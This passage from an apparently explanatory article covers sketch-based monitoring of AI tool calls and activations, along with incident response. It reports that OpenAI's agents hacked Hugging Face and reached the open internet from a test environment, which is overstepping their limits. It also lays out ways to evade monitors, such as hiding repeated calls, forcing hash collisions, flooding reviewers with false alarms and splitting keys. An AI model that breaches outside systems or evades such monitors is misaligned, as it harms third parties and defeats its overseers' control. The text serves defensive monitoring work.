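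Teams testing the monitor could try to hide 50,000 identical calls, make another customer's harmless call trigger an alarm, or cause so many false alarms that reviewers overlook a real one. The most useful result is the number of requests each team needed, because the operator can compare it with normal traffic.

### Signs of failure

| Sign | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A call's 19 counters differ widely | Collisions with frequent calls | Count the call exactly from the raw log |
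| Count-Min's estimate exceeds that of Misra-Gries by more than 2,000 | Chosen inputs or a fault | Count the call exactly and draw new hash functions |
| Estimates rise for keys that never occurred | Traffic has outgrown the sketch | Widen the rows or shorten the period |
| The exact sample contains a call with a count above 1,000 that Misra-Gries has not stored | A programming error | Replay the log through a simple reference program |
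| The number of different keys jumps, but the number of calls does not | The key splits one behaviour into many | Correct the key and recount from the raw log |
| Activations shift on the day of a release | A new model version | Start new sketches for the new version |

Some disagreement between rows is normal. In the example with 1,000 frequent calls, each row has about a 0.04% chance of putting a given call in the same counter as one of them. Taking the minimum over the rows usually removes this error. By chance, only about one call in 20 million collides with frequent calls in three or more rows. If this happens more often, the hash functions may not be independent, or someone may be choosing inputs that collide.

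A careful adversary can avoid this sign by raising all 19 counters by the same amount, but comparing the two counting summaries exposes the attack. The Misra-Gries bound holds for any input, so if the two estimates for a call differ by more than 2,000, Count-Min's guarantee has failed for that call. If the Misra-Gries estimate is higher than the Count-Min estimate, the program must have a bug, because no input can cause this as long as different calls have different keys.

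If the log grows to two billion calls a day, Count-Min's error bound doubles to 2,000, and a fixed alarm threshold may produce more false alarms. Ngo (2026), in *Efficient, Adaptable, and Scalable Synopses for Data-Intensive Systems*, points out that conventional sketches fix their size at the start and cannot adapt when the workload changes. Ngo proposes ReSketch, which can change size while running.

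A monitor can also miss a campaign even when all its estimates are correct. Suppose a software update adds a request number to the arguments of every tool call. A campaign of 50,000 otherwise identical calls then produces 50,000 different keys, each with a count of 1. The operator can detect such a change by counting distinct keys with one more HyperLogLog sketch, which takes 12 KB.

Activations may shift because the operator has updated the model or because users are asking about different things. To tell these apart, the operator can run a fixed set of prompts through the model every hour. If the activations for these prompts also shift by more than small rounding differences, the model or the software that runs it has changed; otherwise, the traffic has changed. Published tests of activation sketches cover only small networks, so they don't show how large a shift to expect from an ordinary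 update of a language model.

### From an alarm to the evidence

A sketch cannot reproduce a record, so the operator needs to keep raw data for investigating alarms. Zhu and colleagues, for example, designed PromSketch as a fast cache in front of the stored measurements. Its sketches cover 70% of the functions that Prometheus offers for summarising data over time, and Prometheus can compute the rest from the stored data.

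If there is too much raw data to keep, the operator can hold all of it briefly and save only the part related to an alarm. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2022) built such a system for web services and compared it to a car's dash-cam in *The Benefit of Hindsight*. Each server writes a detailed trace of every request into its own memory and overwrites the oldest traces when the memory is full. When a program detects a symptom, such as an error or a slow response, a coordinator collects the parts of that request's trace from all the servers that handled it.

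Zhang and colleagues tested the system, Hindsight, on a simulated service with 93 components, modelled on traffic at Alibaba. They marked 1% of requests as problem cases.

| Method | Problem cases with a complete trace |
|---|---|
| Trace a random 1% of requests | About 1% |
| Send all traces to a central collector and filter them there | About 100% at 1,000 requests per second, 28% at 3,000 |
| Hindsight | 99 to 100% at every load |

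Hindsight reduced the service's maximum throughput by less than 3.5%. When a faulty alarm went off for half of all requests, it still saved nearly all the traces for two rarer types of alarm, because it limits each type separately. When servers have to drop traces, they rank them by a hash of the request's identifier, so they all drop the same ones. An AI monitor could rank conversations in the same way to avoid keeping only part of a conversation.

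Hindsight's buffer is too short for alarms based on counts. With the default of 1 GB per server, it holds about a minute of traces. With 100 MB, the system recovered more than 90% of traces when the alarm came three seconds late, but less than 20% when it came 6.4 seconds late. If a monitor acts on a sketch at the end of each hour, the earliest records behind an alarm are an hour old. The buffer therefore has to cover the sketch's whole period plus the time people need to react.

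An alert can come many days after an attack begins. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the main part of the attack began on July 8 and that an internal monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert on July 19. The next day, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible. By the time of the alert, a one-week buffer would have lost the first four days of the main attack.

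Tool calls are small enough to keep in a much longer buffer. At 500 tokens or 2 KB per call, a billion calls a day take up 2 TB daily, or 60 TB over thirty days. By Ngo's figures, a network link running at 100 gigabits per second carries 45 TB in an hour. Network operators therefore depend on summaries much more than AI companies do, unless a law or contract limits how long a company may keep the text.

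On a machine that processes 10,000 tokens per second, a 64 GB buffer would hold about five seconds of activations from all 80 layers, or six and a half minutes from one layer. The operator has to recompute older activations from the text.

An alarm about a frequent tool call could lead to the following steps:

1. The program copies the sketches and all raw records with that key to separate storage, so that nothing overwrites them. It also copies the conversations that contain these calls.
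2. It counts the copied records exactly. If the count is below the threshold, the alarm was false, and the operator blocks nobody.
3. Reviewers read a sample of the conversations and decide whether the calls are harmful.
4. If they need activations, the program reruns the same version of the model on the copied text.

The program can find the records by searching a day's log, which takes about 33 minutes at one gigabyte per second. Rerunning the model on 50,000 calls of 500 tokens each takes about 42 minutes on the machine from the example, or longer if the calls come at the end of long conversations. Storing one layer's activations for these calls would take 410 GB, so it is better to apply probes during the rerun and keep only the scores.

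Alarms from the other summaries give the operator less to search for. HyperLogLog shows that a tool has more users but not who they are, so the program has to collect their account names from the raw log. Frequent Directions shows a new direction but doesn't link it to any conversation. The operator can rerun the model on a random sample of recent conversations, score each one by how strongly its activations point in the new direction, and have reviewers read those with the highest scores.

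Researchers who study AI agents also work from full records. UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes an analysis of 6,390 test transcripts that found refusals and faulty tool calls. After the attack on Hugging Face, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, called for independent investigations. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks thorough investigators would need complete transcripts and the ability to run all the models involved. The raw log and the archived model version are therefore as much a part of the monitor as the sketches.

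Someone also has to act on the alarm. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team at OpenAI saw models reaching the open internet from their test environment in late May and that an alert in June did not stop the evaluation. An operator should decide in advance who receives each type of alarm, how quickly they must respond and whether they may shut down the model without asking anyone else. A replay can also test how people respond, if those on duty don't know the alarm is a drill.
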